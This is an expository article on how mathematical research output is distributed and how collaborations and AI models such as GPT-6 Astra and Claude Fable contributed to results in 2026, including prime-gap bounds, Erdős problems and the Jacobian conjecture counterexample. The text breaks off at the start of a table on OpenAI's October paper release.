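After very able life scientists died, others in the life sciences published more. This is almost the reverse of the Soviet case, in which very able mathematicians arrived and others published less. Both cases suggest that a field gains less from having an exceptional researcher than that researcher's own publications would indicate.

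But the deaths don't show that the stars were unnecessary. The study covers people who had already made their reputations, often long before they died. Their early discoveries may have created the field newcomers later entered. Losing a star at 60 is also very different from losing one at 25, when most of their important work might still lie ahead.

### Why unequal output need not mean equally unequal ability

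In 1926 the mathematician and statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had written. The number who wrote n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Under this rule, known as Lotka's law, about 61% of authors write just one paper.

American mathematicians' output is also very unequal, though less bunched at the bottom. In Borjas and Doran's data for 1978 to 1991, the median mathematician published three papers, the average was 6.7 and the most prolific published 232. If output measured ability, the most prolific mathematician would be about 77 times as able as the median one.

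William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested in 1957 that much smaller differences could produce this kind of inequality. He had looked at the publication records of research laboratories and noticed that the logarithm of a scientist's output roughly followed a bell curve. Multiplying many independent factors together produces this pattern.

Publishing a paper, in this account, requires a scientist to do eight things:

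- think of a good problem
- work on it effectively
- recognize a worthwhile result
- decide when to stop and write it up
- write well enough
- make use of criticism
- submit the paper to a journal
- persist with any changes the journal wants

If output is the product of these eight factors, someone who is 50% better at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8), and someone 10% better at each will publish 2.1 times as much.

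The same arithmetic applies to a whole population. Suppose each of the eight skills varies independently, and a person one standard deviation above the median at a skill is about 35% better at it. The best tenth of people at any one skill then have only 16% of the total amount of that skill, but the most productive tenth of researchers write a third of all the papers. A researcher at the 99th percentile of output publishes seven times as many papers as the median researcher, but needs to be only 28% better at each skill.

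Shockley's model also explains why improving a single skill can be disappointing. Someone who becomes 50% better at solving problems, but no better at anything else, publishes only 50% more. Someone who never finishes a paper publishes nothing, however good they are at solving problems.

The model fits the data, but so do explanations based on luck or on the advantages that early success brings. The olympiad results make luck alone an unlikely explanation, because the scores came before the careers. But scoring 11 points higher was associated with only about a third more publications. Measured problem-solving ability therefore explains a small part of the very wide range in output, at least among people good enough to reach the olympiad.

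If a star publishes 26 times as much as a colleague because of eight modest advantages, more researchers might partly substitute for better ones. A team could combine people who are good at different things, with one person finding the problems and another writing up the results. That would not help with a proof that requires one person to combine several insights.

### Whether great scientists need ordinary ones

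In *The Revolt of the Masses*, José Ortega y Gasset called the people behind much of experimental science "astoundingly mediocre". He argued that they succeeded through specialization, because someone with a narrow task and a reliable method can get useful results without deep understanding. On this view, a genius assembles what thousands of ordinary researchers have already prepared.

The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole suggested in *The Ortega Hypothesis* that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists, because physicists mostly cited a small elite.

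The German figures support the same conclusion, since fewer than a fifth of the mathematics professors accounted for nearly half the citations. But citations are a poor measure of the kind of contribution Ortega had in mind. A physicist may cite one famous review article instead of the hundred careful measurements it summarizes. A mathematician who avoids a dead end because three colleagues have already tried it will probably cite none of them.

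Hiring fewer researchers could still harm a field even if the Coles were right about who produced the important work. Nobody knows in advance which new researchers will be exceptional, so a smaller intake would probably exclude some of them. Ordinary researchers also teach students, referee papers and check proofs.

The best test would be to remove many ordinary scientists, leave the eminent ones in place and see whether they became less productive. Of the historical events, the German dismissals come closest to this, because some departments lost mostly professors of below-average quality. Waldinger found that losing local colleagues of any kind did not reduce the output of those who stayed. However, they could still read the work of ordinary mathematicians elsewhere.

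## How mathematicians divide the work on one problem

Sharing work through papers is slow. Mathematicians have sometimes worked together in public on a single problem, and the best record of how they did it comes from work on the gaps between prime numbers.

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. The average gap is about 14 near a million and 21 near a billion. Even so, pairs only 2 apart, such as 11 and 13, keep appearing, and according to the twin prime conjecture they never run out. Until 2013 nobody could prove this for a gap of any fixed size, however large. Then Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who worked alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Within about a year, others reduced that figure to 246.

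### The parts of a prime gap proof

Zhang's proof and the later ones begin with a list of numbers, such as 0, 2 and 6, to add to a starting number n. The aim is to show that for infinitely many n, at least two of the results are prime. Those two primes are then at most 6 apart, the width of the list. Some lists can't work, such as 0, 2 and 4, where one of the results is always a multiple of 3. Mathematicians therefore use "admissible" lists, for which no prime always divides at least one of the results.

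A longer list gives more chances of finding two primes, but it is also wider. Zhang needed 3.5 million numbers. Lowering the bound means making do with fewer, and people can work towards that in several ways:

- Prove that primes spread out more evenly. About equal numbers of primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9, for example, which are the possible remainders after division by 10. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 guarantees this kind of evenness, on average, for divisors up to about the square root of the primes in question.
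- Choose better weights, which are formulas that favor values of n likely to produce primes. Together with the evenness result, the weights determine how short the list can be.
- Find a narrower list of the same length, mostly by computer search.

Someone searching for narrow lists needs to know only the required length, and can ignore how the others arrived at it.

### From 70 million to 246

Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had already shown that, for primes of size about x, raising the limit on divisors from x^(1/2) to any fixed higher power of x would give a finite bound, as Charton, Hong and colleagues recount in *A new bound for small gaps between primes*. Zhang raised the limit to x^(1/2 + 1/584) for divisors that have only small prime factors.

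About a month later, Pintz (2013) lowered the bound to 2,530,338 in *A note on bounded gaps between primes*. A better list from Andrew Sutherland then cut it to 2,326,476, an 8% improvement that required no new number theory.

Meanwhile Terence Tao organized Polymath8, an online collaboration that anyone could join. Participants worked on all parts of the proof at once. They went nearly 14 times as far beyond the square root as Zhang had, reaching an exponent of 1/2 + 7/300, and reduced the bound to 4,680.

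James Maynard, who had just finished a doctorate, then found a better kind of weight. Earlier weights were based on the product of all the numbers the list produced, while Maynard's treated each number separately. They worked so well that the proof needed only the 1965 theorem and not Zhang's advance. Tao independently discovered the same basic idea at about the same time. Maynard then joined Polymath8 to improve the new method.

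| Bound | Numbers in the list | Who | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 | Zhang | Evenness beyond the square root |
| 4,680 | 632 | Polymath8 | Improvements to every part of Zhang's proof |
| 600 | 105 | Maynard | A new kind of weight |
| 246 | 50 | Polymath8, with Maynard | Better weights of the new kind, found partly by computer |

Zhang's and Maynard's steps each needed a new idea, while the Polymath8 steps needed the work of many people. The division isn't exact, because Polymath8 also found new techniques. But its participants were improving a proof that already worked, so they could tell at once whether a change had helped.

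The size of each reduction is a poor guide to its importance. Polymath8's first phase cut the bound by a factor of 15,000 and Maynard cut it by a factor of eight, yet Maynard's method replaced much of what Polymath8 had done. Zhang's step can't be measured this way because there was no earlier bound.

Figures in *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) show how little was left to gain from better weights alone. In the basic version of Maynard's method, a list works if the best weights score above 4. Polymath8's weights scored 4.002 for a list of 54 numbers but only 3.986 for 53. Lewulis found much simpler weights that raised the score for 53 to 3.990, still below 4. For a list of 50, no weights in the basic version can score above 3.992. Polymath8 got to 50 only by relaxing the conditions on the weights.

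### The bound in 2026

The bound stayed at 246 for 12 years, until Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*. Estimates like Zhang's cover larger divisors than the 1965 theorem, but only some of them, and for pairs of primes Polymath8 had lost more from this restriction than it gained from the extra range. Stadlmann constructed weights that use the 1965 theorem where it applies and the newer estimates beyond it, which made Polymath8's 2013 work on those estimates useful again.

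Stadlmann described the result as a proof of concept. Some of the calculations took days, and limited time and computing power restricted the improvement to the smallest possible step, from a list of 50 numbers to one of 49, which lowered the bound by 6. Three days later Charton and colleagues, at the AI company Axiom Math, lowered it by another 28, to 212. They credited the analytic ideas to Stadlmann, sharpened parts of the argument and searched for better parameters on a computing cluster.

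OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*, dated a day before Stadlmann's paper, gives a bound of 186 and credits the proof to the model GPT-6 Astra. Polymath8 proposed a similar way of enlarging the range of possible weights in 2014, but warned that the integrals would be hard to evaluate for lists of around 50 numbers. This published suggestion went unused for 12 years, possibly because few people had time to pursue it or because it was too hard, but the record doesn't show which.

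Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who used the model, described the work to Han (2026) in *Twin prime gap record falls to 186*. Su first reached a bound of 240 on August 15, then got to 188 fairly quickly. Getting from 188 to 186 took the most work. Su does not consider 186 a major mathematical breakthrough and ranks it far below Zhang's proof that some bound exists.

The lowest bound posted so far seems to be 182, from *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), which GPT-6 Astra wrote with prompts from the mathematician Romyar Sharifi. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists five reports from August 30 to September 3, with bounds of 240, 240, 236, 212 and 186. Anthropic also announced a bound of 188. The groups duplicated a lot of effort, although they used different methods, some of which may prove useful elsewhere.

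More work of the same kind probably won't prove the twin prime conjecture. Andrew Granville, quoted in Broughan's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, wrote that the existing techniques would give a gap of 12, or arguably 6, if people could push them to their limit. Getting from 6 to 2 needs a new idea because the usual methods can't reliably tell primes from products of two primes, and better calculations don't remove that obstacle.

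### The first Polymath project

Polymath8 followed an experiment that Timothy Gowers began on a blog in 2009. Gowers asked whether a large group could solve a problem by publicly posting even half-formed ideas. The group tried to find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem.

The theorem is about a game like tic-tac-toe, played on a grid with many dimensions. Suppose a player marks 1% of the cells in a grid that is three cells wide in every direction. If the grid has enough dimensions, the marked cells must include a complete line, however the player chooses them. The same is true for any other fixed percentage and width. Furstenberg and Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

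Participants had the main argument in about six weeks. By then, 27 people had written roughly 800 mathematical comments, according to a count that Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen published. That was a large collaboration for mathematics, but not a massive one. The participants ranged from a high-school teacher to Tao, but a small core, including Gowers, Tao and the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell, did much of the work.

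The small contributions still mattered. Someone whose only comment mentions a related theorem may save an expert a week of work. Comment counts therefore can't show how well the core group would have done alone, but they do suggest that opening a project to thousands of readers adds far fewer than thousands of researchers.

Many later Polymath projects stalled. Newcomers had to read hundreds of comments before they could say anything new, and an organizer had to keep summarizing the discussion. When progress slowed, people went back to their own research. A paper under a collective pseudonym also did little to help a young mathematician get a job.

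A stalled project could still be useful. Polymath5, which began in 2010, worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem. In any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, one can choose a step size, such as 3, and add up every third term until some stopping point. The question was whether the total can always be made as far from zero as desired by choosing the step size and stopping point. The group reduced this to a question about sequences with a special multiplicative structure, then got stuck. In 2015 a reader of Tao's blog suggested a connection with Tao's recent work on such sequences. Tao soon used the group's reduction to prove that the answer was yes.

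### Twenty-two million small questions

In September 2024 Tao started the Equational Theories Project, which divided its work much more thoroughly. It studied algebraic laws such as x∘y = y∘x, where ∘ can be any rule for combining two things into one. Participants listed the 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times and asked whether each one implied each of the others, which made 4,694 × 4,693 questions, or about 22 million.

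Rock-paper-scissors shows that the law x∘y = y∘x doesn't imply the law (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z). Let x∘y be the winner when x plays y. The order doesn't matter, so x∘y = y∘x. But (rock∘paper)∘scissors is scissors, while rock∘(paper∘scissors) is rock.

A program can look for such counterexamples by brute force. There are only 19,683 possible operations on three objects, but about 4.3 billion on four. Other programs searched for proofs, and one answer often settled many more. For example, if law A implies law B and B implies law C, then A implies C.

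Dozens of people took part, some without formal training in the subject. They did not have to trust each other's work, because Lean checked the proofs. Programs answered the great majority of the questions within weeks, but a small remainder needed new constructions and took months. Participants completed the Lean version in April 2025.

This collaboration may have answered more questions than any other in the history of mathematics, but hardly anybody needed most of the individual answers. The project is better evidence about how to organize work than about how quickly many people can produce important results.

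### When a problem can be divided

These cases suggest that a problem is easy to divide if it has separable parts, if checking a contribution takes much less work than producing it, and if everyone can see what remains to be done.

Parts of a problem are separable when people can work on one without waiting for another to reach its final form. In the prime gap proofs, a better list still helps if somebody else improves the weights. In the Equational Theories Project, most questions didn't depend on each other. The search for a new proof of the Hales–Jewett theorem was harder to split because participants didn't know what the parts would be.

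The time it takes to check contributions limits how many people can usefully take part. Suppose a contributor needs ten hours to produce something worth checking, and the organizer needs one hour to check it and fit it in. The organizer can then keep up with ten contributors working the same hours, and an eleventh only lengthens the queue. If Lean reduces the organizer's hour to three minutes, the limit rises to 200 contributors. For the 22 million implications, a program could also generate the Lean statements from one list of laws.

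Mathematicians can choose to check only some parts of a proof this way. According to MathWorld, the Lean proof of the bound of 186 assumed two established estimates and a set of numerical bounds, and a separate program checked the numerical bounds.

When people can see what remains to be done, they avoid answering the same question twice. Polymath8 kept a public table of its latest records, so a newcomer could see which figure to beat. The Equational Theories Project published a list of unanswered implications. But such a list also shows competitors where to look. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves, which would make open collaboration harder just as checking becomes easier.

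These conditions often hold only after someone has had the main idea. Before Zhang's proof, no organizer could have assigned the task of lowering the bound from 70 million. A list of remaining tasks in 2013 would not have included inventing Maynard's weights, because anyone able to write that down would already have had the idea.

### AI and the size of research teams

Scientists who use AI tend to work in larger teams, but in mathematics, individuals using AI now produce research that used to require collaborators. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) presents a model in which both can be true.

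A laboratory has one leader, who supplies judgment, and assistants, who carry out the work. When AI takes over some of the assistants' tasks, each project needs fewer people. But projects also become cheaper, so the leader runs more of them. Whether the laboratory ends up with more or fewer assistants depends on which effect is larger.

With Fourie's benchmark values, AI does a task for a tenth of what an assistant costs, and output rises with the amount of work raised to the power 0.6. If AI does a share s of the tasks, then compared with a laboratory that has no AI,

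> number of assistants = (1 − s) × (1 − 0.9s)^(−2.5)

The last factor is the growth in the total amount of work. For a laboratory that starts with ten assistants, this gives:

| Share of tasks AI does | Total work | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 10 |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 22 |
| 80% | 24 times | 48 |
| 93% | 93 times | 65 |
| 99% | 255 times | 25 |
| All | 316 times | 0 |

A biology laboratory where people must do half of the tasks never gets beyond the second row, so better AI only makes its team larger. In mathematics, AI might eventually be able to do all of the assistants' tasks. The number of assistants would then rise until AI does about 93% of the work, and then fall to zero. With these values, teams eventually shrink only in fields where people must do less than 7.4% of the tasks.

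Fourie predicts that teams in the most exposed fields (algebra and number theory, and theoretical computer science) will peak around 2027 if researchers adopt AI immediately, or 2028 with a realistic delay. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100% of the tasks, there is only about a 50% chance that a peak occurs at all.

The existing data are not enough to test this yet. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints up to December 2025 and found no detectable link between AI's improving abilities and differences in team size across types of work. In a survey from early 2026, only 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used AI agents that write code, and most of the growth in use had come since late December, so an effect on team size would hardly have had time to appear in publications.

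The model also assumes that wages and the price of AI stay fixed, and that the laboratory always has more projects worth doing. The second assumption looks doubtful at the point in the table where one leader directs 316 times as much work. Tao has warned that good open problems may become scarce as AI systems use them up. If good problems do become scarce, laboratories would expand less, and teams would peak earlier or never grow.

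A more basic assumption is that judgment stays human and doesn't improve, however good AI becomes at everything else. That fits the Equational Theories Project, in which Tao chose the question and programs did most of the searching. It fits the bound of 186 less well, because Su, a statistician, chose the problem but left specialists in number theory to judge the technical details. If AI also supplies the leader's judgment, the model can no longer be used to estimate how many people a team needs.

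## AI on neglected problems and on problems people had long tried

An AI system no better than a competent graduate student could solve plenty of open problems if no competent graduate student had ever tried them. Terence Tao and others explained the first AI successes this way. Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions scattered across papers and lectures, many of which hardly anyone had worked on. A system that tries them all will find the easy ones, and doing so takes a lot of attention but not much ability.

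Daniel Litt similarly told Epoch AI that trying "the first dumb thing you would think of" still takes a mathematician a few days, and that the mathematician usually has something better to do. With AI, such attempts take very little effort. Litt judged the open problems AI had solved by then to be about as hard as easy or middling olympiad problems.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom (not the economist who measured research productivity) runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one, so a problem could be marked open even if nobody had tried to solve it.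 Using GPT-5, Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as known.

In the following months, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old papers, according to Scientific American. New solutions were rarer. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through 700 problems that the site listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the agent found answers to 13, of which eight were already in the literature and five seemed new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four as new, and either count is less than 1% of the problems Aletheia tried.

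Some of the solved problems were also easy. Problem #397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 contest for choosing China's olympiad team. Problem #728 was open, but known methods were enough to solve it.

In Patel's early 2026 podcast interview *Terence Tao*, Tao said that AI had helped solve about 50 Erdős problems, almost all of which had "basically no literature". Erdős had posed them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually without writing anything up. According to The Decoder's summary of Tao's warning, a problem that stayed open for 50 years probably did so because nobody had seriously tried to solve it. Neglect is a convincing explanation for these early results.

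### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose one AI model solves 1% of the 1,000 problems people give it, and another solves half of the 20 they give it. Each solves ten problems, so anyone who sees only the announced solutions will think the models equally good, even though the first model's results come mainly from attention and the second's mainly from ability.

Most public evidence has this defect. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao described the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." He told Patel that systematic tests on the Erdős problems had a success rate of about 1% or 2% per problem.

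Tao also described attempts to make progress by adding attention without a better model. After a month in which AI solved several problems by itself, at least three groups ran the leading models on every open problem at once. They found old papers and made minor observations, but got no further solutions from AI alone. Tao compared the models to machines that could jump over walls up to two meters high, and expected them to clear a few more walls after the next big advance. The lack of further solutions is what one would expect if most of the remaining problems were out of reach for those models, though the groups may have stopped too early.

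### Harder problems from the same list

Later models solved more problems, including ones that many people had tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that Bloom had picked from the open problems for their difficulty and interest. Mathematicians had studied most of them for decades. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

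A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. The other four models (two earlier ones from OpenAI and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable) resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more.

| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | A network can need infinitely many colors even if every finite part is extremely close to needing only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
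| #126 | The sums of pairs from any n whole numbers have many more than log n different prime factors between them | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | If all sums of numbers from a set are different, its largest number can't be too small | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 describes how fast networks can gain links while avoiding some pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

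Altogether the attempts cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the original run, and raised the number of solutions from two to five. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, all of which failed. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, there would have been a 97% chance of at least one success. So extra attention helped with a few problems near the limit of the model's ability but had no visible effect on the rest.

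Neglect can't explain why Astra did better than the other four models, because all five worked on the same problems. They also had the same budget in dollars, though a dollar buys different amounts of work from different models, and having to write proofs in Lean may have held some back. Even so, Astra solved #74 in all six attempts, for at most $271 each, while each of the others failed with $300, which is good evidence of a difference in ability.

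Astra resolved 3% of this hard selection, while Aletheia had found new solutions to less than 1% of a list full of neglected problems. This is some evidence against neglect being the main reason for AI's successes, since AI should then do much worse on famous problems than on obscure ones. The comparison is rough, because the systems and probably the budgets were different.

*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports a similar comparison on another set of open problems. GPT-6 Astra had two hours for each problem and solved none. OpenAI's internal models then returned answers to 21 of them, and the researchers judged ten of the answers to be genuine solutions. Both attempts were on the same problems, so the amount of attention people had given them was the same. But the internal models ran with OpenAI's own supporting software and possibly for much longer, so the comparison doesn't show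 how much of the difference came from ability and how much from working time.

### A wrong turn at move one

If many people have worked on a problem, they might have missed the solution because they all looked in the same direction or because the necessary step was beyond them.

Tao's remark that people "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" was about Erdős problem #1196. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Erdős defined a score for such sets and conjectured that the highest possible score falls toward 1 as the numbers get larger. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture in 2022, tried to prove this one and got stuck.

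In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro and got a proof from a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. Earlier attempts had all started with the same standard steps. The model started instead with a formula well known in related areas that nobody had applied to this kind of question. Its write-up was poor, and Lichtman and Tao later shortened the proof.

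This problem is the clearest example of experts all taking the same approach. They had tried to solve it, and they already knew the tool they needed. The solution came from a single prompt, but it took more work than that suggests, because Price and others had been giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT for months.

### The unit distance conjecture

How many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart? A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős found in 1946 that a grid can give more pairs if the unit is longer than the grid spacing. On a large grid with whole-number coordinates, a typical point has 12 others at distance 5, because 5² equals 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances 1, which gives almost 6n pairs.

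Larger grids allow distances that occur in more directions, but the number of neighbors per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points could do much better. He expected the number of pairs to stay below n^1.01 once n was large enough, and the same to hold for any other fixed exponent above 1.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Mathematicians know many larger number systems of this kind, whose elements take more than two whole numbers to describe. The model generalized the grid by keeping the elements within a fixed size and moving to systems with more and more dimensions, whereas the obvious approach is to choose one system and use more and more of its elements.

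In each system, the model took the points in a bounded region and projected them onto the plane. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that there are systems in which the points don't become too sparse as the number of dimensions, d, increases. The number of points and the number of neighbors each point has at distance 1 can then both grow exponentially with d. Suppose, for example, that there are n = 100^d points and each has 2^d neighbors. Since 2 is about 100^0.15, each point has about n^0.15 neighbors, and the number of pairs at distance 1 grows like n^1.15.

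*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. Erdős had conjectured that no fixed excess was possible, so even an excess this small disproves the conjecture.

Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, so it was not neglected. But most of them had probably tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős always believed it and decades passed without a better construction. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. The model, by contrast, spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample.

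Bloom lists four things a human would have needed to make the discovery: a lot of time for this problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith that other number systems were worth exploring, and a good knowledge of the relevant number theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

But some people did look in the right direction. Jacob Tsimerman briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems with a limited number of dimensions. Tsimerman also thought of letting the number grow, but describes this as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. Will Sawin points out that the obvious generalization gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever system one chooses, so it offers no hint that a sequence of systems would do better.

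Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to find it. The first hint here might be to look for a counterexample, the second to generalize the grid, and the third to let the number of dimensions grow. An expert without k yes-or-no hints can instead try all 2^k combinations. Ten hints would mean 1,024 combinations, and if each took a month to explore, one person would need 85 years. A large group could do it much faster, and so could an AI system that runs many attempts at once. Attention can therefore replace insight on a problem that needs few hints, provided somebody is willing to work through the combinations.

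Gowers guesses that this proof needs fairly few hints. Melanie Matchett Wood goes further and believes that the experts who checked the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one. She adds that nobody had a particular reason to do so. This is plausible, but being told to look for a counterexample is one of the most valuable hints. The best explanation of the result is that people had mostly looked in one direction, and the few who looked elsewhere gave up early on a long and unpromising route.

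Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea. By September that distinction was less reassuring, because three of Astra's five results on the harder Erdős problems were proofs.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps built from polynomials, such as the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). Subtracting y² from the first coordinate reverses this map. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how it stretches area or volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points close enough to each other always go to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original, so even points that are far apart never go to the same place.

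In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which Claude Fable 5 had found. With u standing for 1 + xy, it is

> F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check the three points by hand. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke the next morning to find that someone had already checked the result in Lean.

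Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why brute force would be very unlikely to succeed. The map's polynomials have degree up to 7, and the determinant for three polynomials of degree 7 could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant term would have to be zero. Three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao gives 1,299 conditions and counts only the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial, but the imbalance is similar.) Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try.

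A more structured search could be much shorter. Tao describes a geometric explanation that mathematicians found afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways, one for each root that can go into the linear factor, so three different inputs give the same output. The three inputs stay distinct under small changes because the linear factor's root stays separate from the other two. The hard part is restricting this operation so that its inputs form ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why that works.

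Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, found a more elementary route. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts with x + x²y + x³z as one of the three polynomials. Because x is a factor of this polynomial, no polynomial map can reverse a map that includes it. Any choice of the other two polynomials that gives a constant, nonzero determinant is therefore a counterexample. He assumed that the other two had a simple form, made the simplest choice at each later step, and ended up with essentially the map that Claude had found.

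The people who had worked on the conjecture could have done every step of this derivation. But it began with a former student's hint that one component of Alpöge's map had x as a factor. Van den Essen had also assumed that extending the even simpler x + x²y to a three-dimensional counterexample was "too much to hope for", though it turned out to be possible. A finished argument makes it tempting to call the answer obvious, as Tsimerman warned about the unit distance proof.

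Part of this famous problem may also have been somewhat neglected. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* observes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. An old theorem rules out x + x²y as part of a counterexample in two dimensions, which may have discouraged people from trying anything similar in three.

A shared wrong belief, together with too little work on three dimensions, therefore seems a more likely explanation than a lack of ability. The evidence is weaker than for the unit distance problem, where the model's written reasoning is available. Van den Essen notes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, other than by using Claude. Without a count of failed attempts, nobody can tell whether Claude had a good idea early or tried a very large number of poor ones.

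### A problem people had approached from the right side

Erdős's problem #1 is a better candidate for a case where AI went further than the people who had tried the problem. The problem is to find how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Starting at 1 and doubling each time produces a set whose largest number is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

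The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture and had also looked for better sets, and Bohman had reduced the fraction from a half to about 0.22. Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

A shared belief can't be the whole explanation, because some people had worked on exactly the kind of construction needed and had not got far enough. That makes superior ability a more natural explanation here than for the Jacobian or unit distance results. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to known methods, and that experts take time to tell whether an idea is new. They had only begun to study this proof.

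### Records that could separate the explanations

Each explanation makes different predictions about earlier work on a problem, and about what a weaker AI model could do with help.

| Explanation | Earlier work | A weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had looked | Few or no papers or private attempts | Often solves it without help |
| Everybody had looked in the same direction | Many attempts that start in the same way | Fails alone, but succeeds with a hint about direction |
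| The step was beyond the people who looked | Many varied attempts, some on the right route | Fails even with the hint |

No study seems to have counted the earlier papers on each problem and compared that number with AI's success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* comes closest, but it contains only hard problems, most of them heavily studied. Running the same models with the same budget on a random sample of obscure problems would allow the comparison.

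A problem's age is a poor measure of how much attention it has received, since a question from 1950 may have occupied hundreds of people or none. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects 717 records of open problems from papers that made substantial use of AI and gives the year of many of them. Because the collection draws on papers, it misses most of the attempts that failed and left nothing to publish.

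*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) sets out a more direct comparison of AI work on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. This could show whether people began with the same moves as the AI. But mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts. Tsimerman mentioned the abandoned counterexample to the unit distance conjecture only after the AI model had found one, and a count of earlier papers would have missed it. Asking people who had worked on a problem what they tried and why they stopped would give a much better record.

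## How much AI effort the major mathematical results of 2026 took

Mathematicians rarely record how long they spend on a problem, but AI companies can measure how much computing their models use. OpenAI has published such figures for several runs in 2026, and they vary widely. The average result in its October release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. A month earlier, about 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem.

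### Four thousand problems in October

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes result. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent.

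The figures below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) and, for Lean, from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

| What one counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
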